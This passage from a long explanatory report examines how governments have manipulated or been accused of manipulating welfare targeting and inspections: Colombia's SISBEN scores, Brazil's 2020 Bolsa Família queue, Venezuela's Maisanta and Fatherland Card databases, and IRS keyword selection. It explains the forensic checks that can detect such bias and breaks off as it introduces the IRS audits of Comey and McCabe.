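
It is also unclear how much harm the cheating did. In 1993, adults at the threshold averaged 4.8 years of schooling and lived in households with about $49 a month per person, adjusted for prices. Many of those who falsely qualified were poor by ordinary standards. Camacho and Conover estimate that the cheating cost about 7% of the health and social security budget, money that could have gone to people who honestly scored below 47.

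### Secret weights

In 2003 the government replaced the system with a second SISBEN, which had a new questionnaire and an algorithm that the DNP kept secret. In certain municipalities, the government also limited interviews and the assignment of benefits before elections. Camacho and Conover cite Bottia, Cardona and Medina (2008), who document that individuals still manipulated the second version.

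The current version, SISBEN IV, is even harder to work out by hand. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) describes its model as quantile gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In such a model the effect of a cement floor depends on the family's other answers, so there is no simple table of points that could leak. According to El Cronista's *Cómo actualizar el Sisbén en 2026*, families now receive a group instead of a numerical score, and each social programme decides whom to admit. The final classification has also moved to the central government. *Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios de Programas Sociales* (Pabón, 2022), a presentation by the DNP's deputy director, lists quality control, monitoring and publication of the classifications among the department's tasks.

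The cliff appeared within months of the DNP showing the algorithm to local officials, which supports keeping the algorithm secret. A clerk who does not know the weights cannot easily tell which answer to change.

Critics object that secrecy also protects the department from scrutiny. Fundación Karisma (2025), a Colombian digital-rights group, points out that the DNP designs and administers SISBEN and controls its database while the classification algorithm stays confidential. In a joint submission to a United Nations expert on poverty, Karisma and Privacy International ask for independent audits of the algorithm and cite a Constitutional Court ruling that people had no adequate way to challenge their classification. That ruling dates from 2001, before the weights became secret, so publishing them would not by itself give families a remedy. The system is also still criticised for missing poor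 people. Rodríguez Rincón (2026), in *Sisbén*, reports on an Amnesty International analysis, published this month, of why two cash programmes fail to reach many people who could receive them and what part the algorithm plays. The IDB, by contrast, credits Colombia's targeting system with making the choice of beneficiaries more transparent.

Both sides have a point. Secret weights guard against manipulation by mayors, who have the answers and want to know the formula. But they do not protect against a national government that chooses weights to suit its own voters, and they make that harder to detect. The forensic checks differ in how much they depend on the algorithm.

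| Check | What an outsider needs | Possible with secret weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Density test | Scores near the threshold | Yes, but family groups alone are not enough |
| Repeated answers | Answers, with place and date | Yes |
| Recomputed scores | Answers, scores and algorithm | No |
| Household surveys | Survey answers and algorithm | No |
| Close races | Scores and election results | Yes |

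Camacho and Conover could run all five because the DNP gave them the records and the algorithm was no longer secret. The DNP could make this routine by letting an independent auditor rerun the current algorithm, and by publishing each version with anonymised records once a new one replaces it. The drawback is delay, as the first SISBEN ended in 2003 and Camacho and Conover's detailed account of it dates from 2010.

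### Scores that survive publication

Computer scientists who study strategic classification assume that people will learn a scoring rule and respond to it. One of their remedies is to give less weight to answers that are easy to fake. The first SISBEN instead gave the most weight to income per person, up to 13.7 of the 100 points, although an interviewer cannot see income by looking around a house. A toilet connected to a sewer, worth 6.8 points, is much harder to fake.

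Moving five points from income to utilities would raise the hypothetical family's score from 48 to about 52, because the family has every utility and very little money. A rule that is harder to cheat may therefore be worse at finding the poor. The change would also deter only families and interviewers, because a clerk who invents 45,000 records can enter a missing sewer connection as easily as a low income.

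The government could also phase the benefit out gradually, so that families gain less from a slightly lower score. If a benefit worth 100 stops at 47, lowering a score from 47.5 to 46.5 gains a family the full 100. If the benefit shrinks evenly between 42 and 52, the same change gains the family only 10, and a mayor has much less to offer for a vote. This works better for cash than for health insurance, which a family either has or does not have. It would also spread false scores over a wide range, so a density test could not detect them from a sharp drop in the number of families at the threshold.

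### Checking answers against state records

Colombia has been trying to rely less on what families tell interviewers. *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026) reports that the planned successor to SISBEN, the Universal Income Registry (RUI), cross-checks data from 47 public bodies. A mayor's clerk would find it hard to alter all of these records. But they contain the most information about people with formal jobs, and a family without social security, like the invented one, may hardly appear in them.

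The switch from SISBEN to the RUI went badly. A June 2026 decree set the start for 1 August, with a transition until 31 October for families already in SISBEN, according to *Presidente Abelardo De la Espriella fortalece y conserva el Sisbén en Colombia* (Narvaez Eraso, 2026). In September, *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén* (Erazo Velasquez, 2026) reported that the new classifications threatened to cut off about half of the families in two cash programmes. The DNP had received more than 112,000 complaints and requests in August and was preparing a decree to keep SISBEN until 31 July 2027 while it recalibrated the algorithms. Press reports disagree on the timetable, and in October *RUI* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026) still gave 31 October as the end of the transition.

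Removing half the families from a programme around the time one president replaces another will attract accusations of political motives, justified or not. The DNP is unusually well placed to answer them because it can classify the same households under both systems. It could publish how many families in each municipality would gain or lose a benefit, and anyone could compare the figures with the presidential vote. If the losses were correlated with the vote even among municipalities with similar incomes and shares of formal jobs, the department would have to explain which of the 47 sources, or which weight, was responsible.

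## Brazil's family benefit in 2020: an automated queue and the Northeast

In Colombia, local officials falsified the answers used to calculate families' scores. The dispute in Brazil was about the national ministry's choice of which registered families would start receiving Bolsa Família, the country's main cash benefit for the poor. In January 2020 the ministry's automated system admitted about 100,000 families. Only 3,035 of them lived in the Northeast, the poorest region and the only one that had voted against President Jair Bolsonaro.

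### Why there was a queue

Town halls registered poor families and recorded their income in a national database. Families with up to 178 Brazilian reais (R$) a month per person, about US$35, could qualify, according to The Brazilian Report. The Ministry of Citizenship then selected new beneficiaries from the database by computer, and a state bank, Caixa Econômica Federal, paid them. The budget set a ceiling on spending, and once the programme reached it, new families who qualified had to wait.

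The programme also relied on an estimate of the number of poor families in each municipality. A 2008 ministerial ordinance called for this estimate, which was based on data from the national statistics office, IBGE. The ministry could compare it with the number of families already being paid to judge how well the programme covered each municipality.

In early 2019 the ministry admitted more than 200,000 families a month. Between June and December the average fell to 5,600, according to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos's (2020) summary of an investigation by the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*. With so few admissions, the order of selection matters much more, because almost everyone else stays in the queue.

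### Grants compared with the waiting list

The ministry gave Congress the January figures, and Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, published the regional totals in March. The table compares these totals with each region's approximate share of the population.

| Region | New grants | Share of grants | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 45,700 | 46% | 42% |
| South | 29,300 | 29% | 14% |
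| Centre-West | 15,000 | 15% | 8% |
| North | 6,600 | 7% | 9% |
| Northeast | 3,035 | 3% | 27% |

All the Northeast's governors belonged to the opposition. The governor of Santa Catarina, a southern state, came from the party Bolsonaro had represented when he was elected. Santa Catarina has an eighth of the Northeast's population but received twice as many grants.

For a poverty benefit, the waiting list is a better baseline than population. Brasil de Fato puts the Northeast's share of the poor families in the queue at 36.8%. If the ministry had distributed the month's grants in proportion, the region would have received about 36,700, twelve times as many as it did. Instituto Humanitas Unisinos instead gives 36.8% as the region's share of all poor families. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because the Northeast's share of people in poverty also implies a large shortfall. The region had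 47% of Brazilians below the poverty line in 2018, and a proportional share would have been about 46,800 grants.

Justice Marco Aurélio (2021) was in charge of ACO 3359, the Supreme Court case over the grants, and his draft vote cited counts of extremely poor families whom the programme did not cover. In December 2019 the Northeast had 939,594 such families, and in January the ministry admitted 0.32% of them. The South had 186,724, and its 29,308 new grants equalled 15.7% of that number. A waiting family in the South was therefore about 49 times as likely to be admitted.

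Because the number of places was fixed, the fair comparison is the single admission rate that would have filled them all. If the Northeast's 939,594 families made up 36.8% of the queue, there were about 2.55 million families in it, and the uniform rate would have been 3.9%. The South would then have received about 7,300 grants, a quarter of its actual number. The South's actual rate could not have been extended to the Northeast, because that would have taken about 147,500 grants, more than the ministry awarded in the whole country.

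A waiting list can be inaccurate because it leaves out poor families who never registered and can include families whose income has risen since they did. But January's grants would have been proportional only if about 95% of the Northeast's waiting families had been listed by mistake.

Figures for a single month can also mislead. The government told the court that it had added 32,121 families in the Northeast in the first three months of 2020, while the South and Southeast received 68% of all new grants. The remaining 32% included the Northeast's 32,121 grants and at least the 21,600 that the North and Centre-West had received in January, so the three-month total was at least 168,000. The Northeast's share was therefore at most 19%, well above its 3% in January but still only about half its share of the queue.

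### The injunction and the missing data

Seven northeastern states sued the federal government, and Alagoas later joined them. On 20 March 2020, Marco Aurélio granted an injunction in *Medida Cautelar na Ação Cível Originária 3.359 Distrito Federal*. He ordered the government to release data justifying the concentration of cuts in the Northeast, to treat the region's registered families like those elsewhere, and to release money for new entrants uniformly across the states. He also suspended all cuts for as long as the Covid-19 state of calamity lasted.

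"Uniformly" could mean several things. If every state had received the same number of January's grants, the Northeast would have received about 33,200, since it has nine of Brazil's 27 states, counting the Federal District. If families in every state had been admitted from the queue at the same rate, the region would have received 36,700. In his 2021 draft, Marco Aurélio chose a clearer standard, proportionality to IBGE's measures of poverty and extreme poverty.

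The states had also complained that in March the government removed more than 158,000 families from the programme, 61% of them in the Northeast. This is weaker evidence than the January grants, because about half of all beneficiary families lived there. Longer trends are stronger evidence. The number of beneficiary families in the Northeast fell 7%, from 7.19 million in May 2019 to 6.66 million in March 2020. In the Southeast it stayed about the same, and in the South it rose from 832,000 in January 2019 to 949,000 in March 2021.

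After the injunction the Northeast's total recovered quickly, to 7.10 million by June 2020. The data took longer to obtain, because the judge could order the cuts stopped but depended on the ministry to explain them. Congresso em Foco (2020) reported that in June the states told the court the government had still not justified the cuts, and asked for a fine of R$50,000 a day. The full court unanimously upheld the injunction in August.

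The emergency aid that began in April 2020 probably limited the harm to families in the queue. It paid R$600 a month, with no waiting list, to people who met its rules. According to the federal audit court (TCU), in April alone the government used the same national database to identify 10.5 million eligible people who were not in Bolsa Família. Many of the families passed over in January must have been among them. Their main loss was the benefit they could have received from January to March.

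### Could a computer discriminate?

When *O Estado de S. Paulo* asked about the January figures, the ministry replied that an automated system granted the benefits impersonally, within the budget ceiling. It did not explain the gap between regions. In court, the government went further and argued that discrimination was impossible because the process was computerised.

If the software really selected every family, no official searched the list for northeastern addresses, and the January result did not come from overrides. But people chose the software's settings, including how many families to admit, which estimate of poverty to use, and whether low coverage in a town should count for more than a family's low income. The budget ceiling explains why only 100,000 families got in, but not why so few of them were northeastern.

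Marco Aurélio answered that the government must follow the constitution and the law however it carries out the policy, and must grant benefits in proportion to regional need. He did not try to work out how the system had produced its result. Under this standard, a court can find a violation from the totals alone, without access to the code or proof that anyone intended the outcome. In the 2020 injunction he had written of retaliation by a leader against the neediest citizens, but in the 2021 draft he relied on the disproportion.

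Under an outcome standard, a judge who looks only at regional totals could forbid a sensible priority along with a partisan one. A ministry might have a good reason to depart from proportionality, for example if the families waiting in one region were much poorer. The draft partly addresses this by ordering the government to state its criteria and publish a timetable for grants, so that anyone could check the reasons against the results. It would also have required the government to release the data behind its suppression of new entries.

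As far as published accounts show, the draft never became the court's judgment. In it, written for an online session dated 25 June 2021, Marco Aurélio refused the prosecutor-general's request for mediation because neither side had shown interest in a settlement. He then retired. The court held a mediation hearing in October after all, according to Congresso em Foco's *No STF, União deve se manifestar sobre cortes no Bolsa Família*. The states wanted to keep computer-generated cancellations suspended until the court had ruled on the government's criteria. The government complained that the injunction obliged it to keep paying about 100,000 families whether or not they still qualified. It also refused to promise that a place freed in one state would go to another family in the same state, arguing that this would treat the states unequally.

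Reports of the case end without a final ruling. On 8 November 2021 the government revoked the decree that had regulated Bolsa Família (Câmara dos Deputados, *Decreto nº 5.209, de 17 de setembro de 2004*, 2004) and replaced the programme with a new one, Auxílio Brasil. By then the lawsuit had secured money for many families, but the states were still asking the court to examine the criteria.

### An outdated estimate or a political choice

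The main innocent explanation is that the municipal poverty estimates were out of date. IBGE's last census before the dispute was from 2010, and a long economic crisis had since reduced family incomes most in the Northeast. Suppose the ministry sends new grants first to the towns where coverage looks lowest, and uses old estimates for two invented towns.

| | Northeastern town | Southern town |
|---|---|---|
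| Poor families, old estimate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poor families now | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Families receiving the benefit | 1,050 | 850 |
| Coverage by the old estimate | 105% | 85% |
| Real coverage | 75% | 85% |
| Families waiting | 350 | 150 |

If the ministry has 150 places, all of them go to the southern town, which appears to need them more. With current estimates, the first 140 would go to the northeastern town, raising its coverage to the southern town's 85%. The region with the longest queue gets nothing, even though nobody in this example knows or cares how the towns vote.

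The regional figures are not enough to show whether political targeting occurred. The South received the most new grants per resident, followed by the Centre-West, Southeast, North and Northeast. Bolsonaro's 2018 vote share followed the same order, from 68.3% in the South to 30.3% in the Northeast. But the North and Northeast are also the two poorest regions, so an old poverty estimate could have produced much the same ranking. The North's low share of grants slightly favours the poverty explanation, because Bolsonaro won the region and it still received fewer grants than its population would suggest.

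There is also evidence of hostility toward the Northeast. In July 2019 Bolsonaro called northeasterners "paraíbas", a slur. The next month *O Estado de S. Paulo* reported that Caixa had given the region's governors and mayors only 2.2% of its new credit for state and local governments, apparently on instructions from the bank's president. This evidence makes a political motive plausible, but it does not connect anyone to the settings of the Bolsa Família system.

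The ministry held records that could have separated the two explanations.

| Record | If an old estimate was responsible | If someone steered the system |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by region before June 2019 | The Northeast's share was already low | Its share fell after officials changed a setting |
| Towns with equal measured coverage | Equal admission rates, however they voted | Higher rates in towns that voted for Bolsonaro |
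| Log of changes to the system | The estimate and priority rule predate 2019 | A change in 2019 with no good reason on file |
| Replay with the recorded settings | Reproduces the January list | Reproduces it, unless officials overrode the result |

The comparison between towns is the most useful because it does not depend on anyone being honest about the settings. An analyst would compare towns in the same state where the old estimate implied the same coverage. Some southern towns voted for Bolsonaro's opponent, Fernando Haddad. If they received as many grants as their neighbours, the case for partisan selection would be much weaker. To make this comparison, the states needed the number of waiting families, the old estimate and the number of new grants for every municipality.

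Replaying the allocation with corrected estimates would show how much of the gap the old figures caused, but not why officials used them. Officials may have known that the estimates were out of date and kept them because of who benefited. The rule would then look neutral, and the motive would appear only in correspondence, as when a government in Ghana prefers one defensible formula to another. The estimates could also be false, as the population figures behind Brazil's revenue sharing were.

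In an audit opened in 2023, the TCU examined whether estimates of the programme's regional coverage were adequate and up to date, and concluded that they were neither. The audit covered the redesigned Bolsa Família that replaced Auxílio Brasil that year, not the programme as it ran in January 2020. The finding makes it more likely that the estimates were already poor in 2020, but it does not establish that they produced the January list. The court's annual report for 2020 mentions another audit, of irregularities in granting and paying the benefit, which the TCU credits with savings of more than R$2 billion. As summarised there, that audit was about improper payments, not eligible families left waiting.

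### Lighter penalties before elections

Officials can also influence who receives a benefit by how strictly they enforce its conditions. Bolsa Família generally required children up to the age of 15 to attend at least 85% of classes. Penalties for repeated failures rose from a warning to a blocked payment and eventually to cancellation. Schools and town halls supplied the attendance records, and the central system applied the penalties.

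Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2020), in *The Political Economy of Program Enforcement*, studied the 2008 municipal elections. Families learned about penalties on different dates depending on the last digit of their identification number, so it was a matter of chance whether they heard just before or just after the vote. In areas where more families heard before the vote, candidates aligned with the president won a smaller share of it. Mayors from the president's coalition therefore had a reason to avoid penalties until after the election.

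The three economists used the close-election method that Brollo and Nannicini had applied to Brazilian infrastructure grants. They found that enforcement before the election was weaker where the mayor belonged to the president's coalition and could run again. They traced the difference to false attendance reports, especially in towns where more pupils went to schools with politically connected head teachers. The president at the time was Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, from Haddad's party, so political steering of Bolsa Família predates Bolsonaro.

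A child who attends 16 of 20 school days has an attendance rate of 80%, and the family faces a penalty. If someone records one absence as a day present, the rate rises to 85% and the family avoids the penalty. An auditor could run a density test at 85% for the months before an election, or compare reported attendance with class registers in a random sample of schools.

The families who escape a penalty are mostly poor, and the leniency helps them. But when the budget is capped, each family that should have lost its place in the program keeps another one waiting, possibly in a town whose mayor has no allies in the federal government.

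## Venezuela: petition lists and the state benefits platform

From 2004, Venezuelan officials could type an identity card number into a program called Maisanta and see whether the holder had signed a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez, so they did not need a proxy for that person's politics. The same screen listed the social programmes the person took part in.

### From signature to database

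Venezuela's 1999 constitution requires a referendum on removing an elected official if 20% of the electorate sign a petition for one. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes three attempts to remove Chávez by petition. The first, from November 2002, asked only for a non-binding vote, and the Supreme Court blocked it. The Electoral Council rejected the second because people had signed it before the midpoint of his term. Nearly 3.5 million people signed the third at official stations in late 2003. It led to a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59%.

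Two months after the first petition, Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, put the signers' names on his website. He later added the names from the other two petitions. He said citizens could use the list to check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. That is a legitimate reason, and the Electoral Council posted similar lists. But in October 2003 Chávez warned on national television that the names of those who signed against him would be "registered for history". A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

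The Maisanta program, which shared its name with Chávez's referendum campaign command, appeared in spring 2004. It covered all 12.4 million registered voters and marked those who had signed the third petition. Its makers had merged the electoral roll with the records of government social programmes. After the recall vote, the lists disappeared from the websites, but copies of the program spread through the public sector.

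### Matching signers to a household survey

Hsieh and colleagues used the government's own list, Maisanta, to look for people the government had harmed. The National Institute of Statistics (INE) ran a regular household survey on work and pay. The survey did not ask about the petitions, but it recorded each person's sex, birth date and parish, a district of about 25,000 people. Maisanta listed every voter's birth date and parish, and the economists inferred sex from first names.

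Parish, sex and exact birth date are enough to identify many people. If a parish has 7,500 adult women, with birth dates spread over 60 years, about seven in ten have a birth date that no other woman there shares. Hsieh and colleagues worked out which petitions, if any, about 10 million voters had signed, and matched these voters to 145,937 respondents to surveys from 1997 to 2006. Matching was harder in large parishes, so they gave more weight to the people they matched there.

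They then used difference-in-differences because signers earned 9.5% more than non-signers before 2002 and had more schooling, so a simple comparison of incomes would have missed any punishment. The table shows how the gap between signers and non-signers changed from its 1997–2002 level, after adjusting for age, sex, schooling and state.

| Signers compared with non-signers | 2003–2004 | 2005–2006 |
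|---|---|---|
| Employment, any petition | +0.5 points | −1.6 points |
| Earnings, any petition | −0.4% | −5% |
| Earnings, first or second petition only | +3% | +1.5% |
| Earnings, third petition | −3% | −9% |

The earnings loss could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, and the employment loss from almost nothing to 3 percentage points. The journal version, *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011), puts the employment loss at 1.3 points.

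The last two rows are the best evidence that the program mattered. People who signed only the first or second petition had also opposed Chávez publicly, and their names had also been online, but Maisanta did not mark them and they had no measurable losses.

The two groups may still have differed in other ways. Hsieh and colleagues model a voter as signing when

T > π × P

where T is the voter's dislike of Chávez, π is the chance that he stays in power and P is the punishment for signing. Comparing incomes measures P correctly only if T is unrelated to the changes in income that voters would have had anyway. If people signed because they could see their own industry declining, the survey would show a loss without any retaliation.

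To check this, Hsieh and colleagues looked at non-signers who resembled the signers. Non-signers with more schooling, or in occupations and sectors where signers were common, had no significant fall in earnings in 2005–2006, so a general downturn for educated workers does not explain the result.

The timing is less clear. In the table, signers of the third petition were already 6 points behind signers of the first two in 2003–2004, more than half the eventual gap of about 10 points. Most of the signers' shift into informal work, which usually pays worse and is less secure, also came in those years. Employers could have found the names online before Maisanta spread, or people whose incomes were already falling may have been more willing to sign again. When the economists split third-petition signers by whether they had signed before, neither group had a clear early loss, but both had lost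 nearly 8% by 2005–2006.

Public employment among signers fell by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level. This drop is too small to explain the whole loss in earnings, since average earnings would have fallen by only about 1% if the workers behind that drop had all ended up on half pay. Signers also moved into lower-paid occupations, so the damage probably extended beyond the government payroll.

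The study supports a strong claim about jobs. It did not test whether officials removed signers from social programmes, although they could have used Maisanta to do so.

### The Fatherland Card

In December 2016, Nicolás Maduro, who became president after Chávez died in 2013, introduced the Fatherland Card, an identity card with a scannable code. The database behind the card grew out of a platform for tracking subsidised food parcels, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2018), which drew on contracts, internal documents and interviews with dozens of current and former employees. The Chinese company ZTE helped to expand the database, and Cantv, the state telephone company, managed it. By late 2018, up to 18 million people, more than half the population, held the card, according to government figures.

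Maisanta recorded one political act, signing a petition. According to employees and screenshots of user data, the homeland card's database held party membership, attendance at events of the ruling United Socialist Party, and whether a person had voted. It also held income, property, medical history and state benefits received. The government said Venezuelans needed the card for medicine, pensions, food parcels and subsidised fuel.

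In the May 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up "red point" kiosks near polling stations, where voters could scan their cards to register for a prize that Maduro had promised. Several cardholders said they then received a text message thanking them for supporting him. The kiosks had also operated during the local elections of December 2017. The OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* cites a news story from those elections, when queues in Caracas to check the card were longer than queues to vote.

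Cantv employees told Reuters that the database recorded whether people voted but not how. In 2018, not voting was a rough sign of opposition, because most of the main opposition parties boycotted the election. A manager said that government offices, including a state bank, sent Cantv lists of their employees to find out who had voted.

The government did not answer Reuters' questions. It justifies the card in the national plan, reproduced in INE (2025), as part of a system to protect the people from "economic war" and foreign sanctions. There was also a practical need. Millions of people had lacked secure identity documents, and a country short of food has good reason to track who receives it, though that does not require recording who attends party events.

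### The platform in 2026

After US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, his deputy Delcy Rodríguez took over (Ma, 2026, *Meet Venezuela's new leader Delcy Rodríguez, a longtime socialist*). *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026) found Patria, the benefits platform linked to the card, still operating under her, with its web domain registered to the ruling party instead of a state agency. The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) reports that a foundation under the vice-president's office manages the platform. Users have to keep updating their personal details and answer surveys to stay eligible. Their answers about relatives and neighbours let officials map the connections of people who never registered.

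CiudadCCS's *Sistema Patria activa bonos del 3 al 8 de agosto* lists August 2026 payments of 11,190 bolívares to heads of household and at least 80,119 bolívares to state employees in positions of trust. The larger payment is tied to certain jobs, so the sevenfold difference is not in itself evidence of a reward for loyalty. Aray's (2026) *Bonos de la Patria del 9 al 14 de noviembre* describes an official monthly schedule still running in November.

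The present government describes the platform as open to everyone. In an August bulletin from INE (2026), the labour minister said that anyone interested could use it to apply for a new training programme. Applicants could also go through local communes or training offices, which weakens the charge that the platform controls all access. The system can still combine political and welfare records, but this does not show whether officials now withhold benefits from opponents.

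### Testing from outside

Few outsiders will have a list as complete as Maisanta. In May 2017 anti-Maduro hackers broke into the card database and shared screenshots showing attendance at party events. A Cantv manager confirmed the breach, and people familiar with the database thought the screenshots looked authentic. But hackers choose what to release, and a field in a record shows only that someone collected the information. To show that officials used it, an analyst has to link it to what happened to people afterwards, as Hsieh and colleagues did. Errors in matching the records usually make the effect look smaller. If a tenth of the people labelled as signers had not signed and lost nothing, a true loss of 10% would appear as 9%.

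Independent surveys can measure who receives help without using state records. The Andrés Bello Catholic University (UCAB) interviewed households between March and June 2025 for its *Encuesta Nacional sobre Condiciones de Vida 2025* (2026), with a planned sample of 11,352. It chose buildings at random from old census areas that it had updated with geographic data. The EUAA reports from these results that food parcels reached 87% of extremely poor households, 84% of other poor households and 63% of non-poor households.

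If poor opponents were excluded from the parcels on a large scale, they would therefore have to be among the missing 13% to 16%. Some of those households may have excluded themselves. Access Now's *Open letter on technology-enabled political violence in Venezuela* reports that distrust of the government led many people to give up the card and the benefits that came with it. A government can thus lose few votes and save money on its opponents without refusing any applications, and a survey of who receives parcels cannot show whether a household was refused or stayed away out of fear.

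Surveys that ask people about their politics can understate or overstate targeting if fear leads some opponents to pose as supporters. Suppose that, of 1,000 households surveyed, 600 support the government and 400 oppose it, and that parcels reach 90% of supporters and 60% of opponents, a gap of 30 points. If 100 opponents chosen at random claim to be supporters, the measured gap shrinks to 26 points. If those 100 are all parcel recipients, who have the most to lose, the gap grows to 45 points.

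Respondents have good reason to doubt promises of anonymity. In the official survey that Hsieh and colleagues used, sex, birth date and place of residence were enough to single out 97% of people. In February 2008 they asked 1,248 Venezuelans directly about job changes. Of roughly 160 who had changed jobs, about 17 said politics had played a part and six refused to answer. If all six refused out of fear, the share of job changes involving politics would rise from 10% to 14%.

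A list experiment reduces the risk to respondents. Half of them see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "an official threatened my benefits". Each person reports only how many are true, so nobody has to say individually that they were threatened. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of people have received a threat. This method is less precise than asking directly. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would be around nine points, and a frightened person may still report too low a number.

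Payment dates are easier to observe because beneficiaries and newspapers publish them. An analyst could compare the dollar value of bonuses before a vote with their dollar value in the same weeks of other years, using dollars to remove inflation. Rodríguez announced in August 2026 that a national consultation would take place on 11 October (INE, 2026), so the weeks before it are an obvious period to test. A rise would not be conclusive, because a government that sets the date can choose a time when it has money. If everyone receives the bonus, its timing may show an attempt to win votes but not discrimination between voters.

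Payment data also do not record promises. Cardholders and people familiar with the system told Reuters that the 2018 voting prizes never arrived. An auditor with complete payment records would therefore find nothing unusual on election day.

Beneficiaries can describe events that payment records omit. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic, said a state doctor refused him insulin and called him "right wing" because he had no card. Reporters could not reach the doctor. One account cannot show whether the doctor was following orders or how often such refusals happened, and the people most afraid of losing help are the least likely to speak. Accounts from officials who carried out the policy are harder to dismiss. A woman who helped run food handouts in Barinas told Reuters that her superiors ordered organisers to warn recipients that officials could trace each vote. She said she told recipients,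 "We'll find out if you voted for or against."

If the Cantv employees were right, the organisers' warning was false, but recipients who believed it could still have changed their votes. If enough of them did, officials would never have had to cut anyone off, and even a full comparison of benefits with votes would show no gap. Researchers therefore have to measure what people believe officials can see as well as what the database holds. They could compare neighbourhoods where organisers gave this warning with similar ones where they did not, if residents of both felt safe enough to answer.

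## United States tax audits: selection by keyword, by lottery and by risk score

An inspection takes up its target's time and money, so a government can use inspections to punish opponents without withholding any benefit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax agency, has no equivalent of Venezuela's Maisanta, because tax returns do not include party affiliation. It has still faced accusations of bias over selecting applications by keyword, and audits by lottery and by risk score.

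### Searching for names

American charities may not take part in election campaigns, and social welfare organisations may do so only if it is not their main activity. The IRS therefore has good reason to look for campaign activity when groups apply for tax-exempt status. TIGTA (2013), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that in early 2010 staff in Cincinnati began selecting applications by name instead. They searched for "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", all common in the names of new conservative groups, and sent the matching applications to a team of specialists.

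By June 2011 the criteria also covered policy positions, such as concern about government debt or criticism of how the country was run. A director learned of these criteria that month and immediately ordered a change, and neutral wording replaced them in July. In January 2012 the specialists went back to using policy positions as criteria without executive approval, and neutral wording replaced them again in May.

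The specialists stopped work for 13 months while waiting for advice from Washington. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of 296 applications and denied none. Another 28 groups had withdrawn, and 160 had been waiting an average of 574 days. Other applications that needed more information took 238 days on average. The IRS sent follow-up questions to 170 groups, and 98 of them got unnecessary ones, such as requests for donors' names.

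TIGTA checked for applications that were wrongly selected and for those that were wrongly missed. It found no sign of significant campaign activity in 91 of the 296 applications. From samples of social welfare applications that the specialists never saw, it estimated that about 185 others did show such signs. The filter had therefore caught about 205 applications correctly and missed about 185, not counting any charities it missed.

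These figures measure accuracy but not whether the selection favored one side, because TIGTA did not sort the groups by political leaning. The IRS had done so in July 2012, using only the groups' names. Of 199 social welfare applications, it classed about three quarters as conservative and fewer than ten as liberal. The imbalance is large, but many conservative groups had formed in those years, so a neutral filter would also have flagged more conservative groups than liberal ones.

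Suppose 200 conservative and 50 liberal applicants show equally strong signs of campaign activity. A neutral filter that catches 60% of each would flag 120 conservative and 30 liberal applicants. A filter that flags 150 and 8 catches 75% of the conservative applicants and 16% of the liberal ones. An auditor has to compare these catch rates, which requires knowing the political leaning of the applicants the filter missed. TIGTA's samples contained 16 missed applications, and sorting even those by leaning would have given a first indication of whether the catch rates differed.

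### The left-leaning terms

After TIGTA's May 2013 report, members of Congress asked at hearings about left-leaning terms that had also been on the IRS lists. TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) counted 259 criteria the IRS might have used between 2004 and 2013 and examined 17 of them. Most of the 259 were about matters such as fraud or links to terrorism. The table shows three of the 17, and its last column covers political cases the IRS handled while the term was in use.

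| Term | Political cases found | Confirmed as picked by the term | Took over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Progressive" | 74 | 4 | 8 of 61 |
| "We the People" | 16 | 8 | 7 of 9 |
| "Occupy" | 6 | 5 | 5 of 5 |

Groups linked to Occupy, the left-wing protest movement, waited about as long as groups with the conservative-sounding phrase "We the People" in their names. The 2010 list also named successors to ACORN, a left-leaning community-organising network that had just collapsed. Eight of the 14 political cases under that heading took over a year.

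The "Progressive" entry is much weaker evidence of equal treatment. All four confirmed cases date from 2005 and 2006, and the IRS moved the term to an archive in January 2010, just before the search for Tea Party groups began. Until the criteria changed in July 2011, the Tea Party coordinators sent progressive cases back to the general queue. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation staff gave TIGTA, that "Tea Party" was shorthand for every potentially political case.

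There was an innocent reason to treat the words differently, since a much larger share of the cases found by "We the People" were political. TIGTA's search for "Progressive" in applicants' names returned 381 cases, of which 73 (19%) were political. Its search for "We the People" returned 27, of which 16 (59%) were political. But almost half of those 16 showed only lobbying or general advocacy, which the law allows within limits, so "We the People" was also a poor guide to campaigning.

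An auditor can test whether a list of search terms is one-sided by running each term, and a matching term from the other political side, over the same past applications. If "Patriots" and its left-wing counterparts predict campaign activity equally well but staff searched only for "Patriots", the list is one-sided. Counting the left-wing and right-wing terms among TIGTA's 17 would not be an adequate test, because congressional staff suggested 11 of them and the selection therefore partly reflects what politicians wanted examined.

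The IRS had no record of which applications 16 of the 17 criteria had selected. TIGTA reconstructed the cases from names and emails years later and did not judge whether any of the 17 criteria was appropriate. In 2013, it had blamed poor management and found no evidence that anyone outside the IRS influenced the criteria, though it relied on officials' own statements for that finding. A bipartisan Senate inquiry also blamed management in 2015.

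### Two FBI directors and a lottery

President Trump fired FBI director James Comey in May 2017, while the FBI was investigating his campaign's ties to Russia. Comey's deputy, Andrew McCabe, became acting director and lost his job the following year. In July 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the IRS had subjected both men to the same rare and intrusive kind of audit, Comey for his 2017 return and McCabe for his 2019 one.

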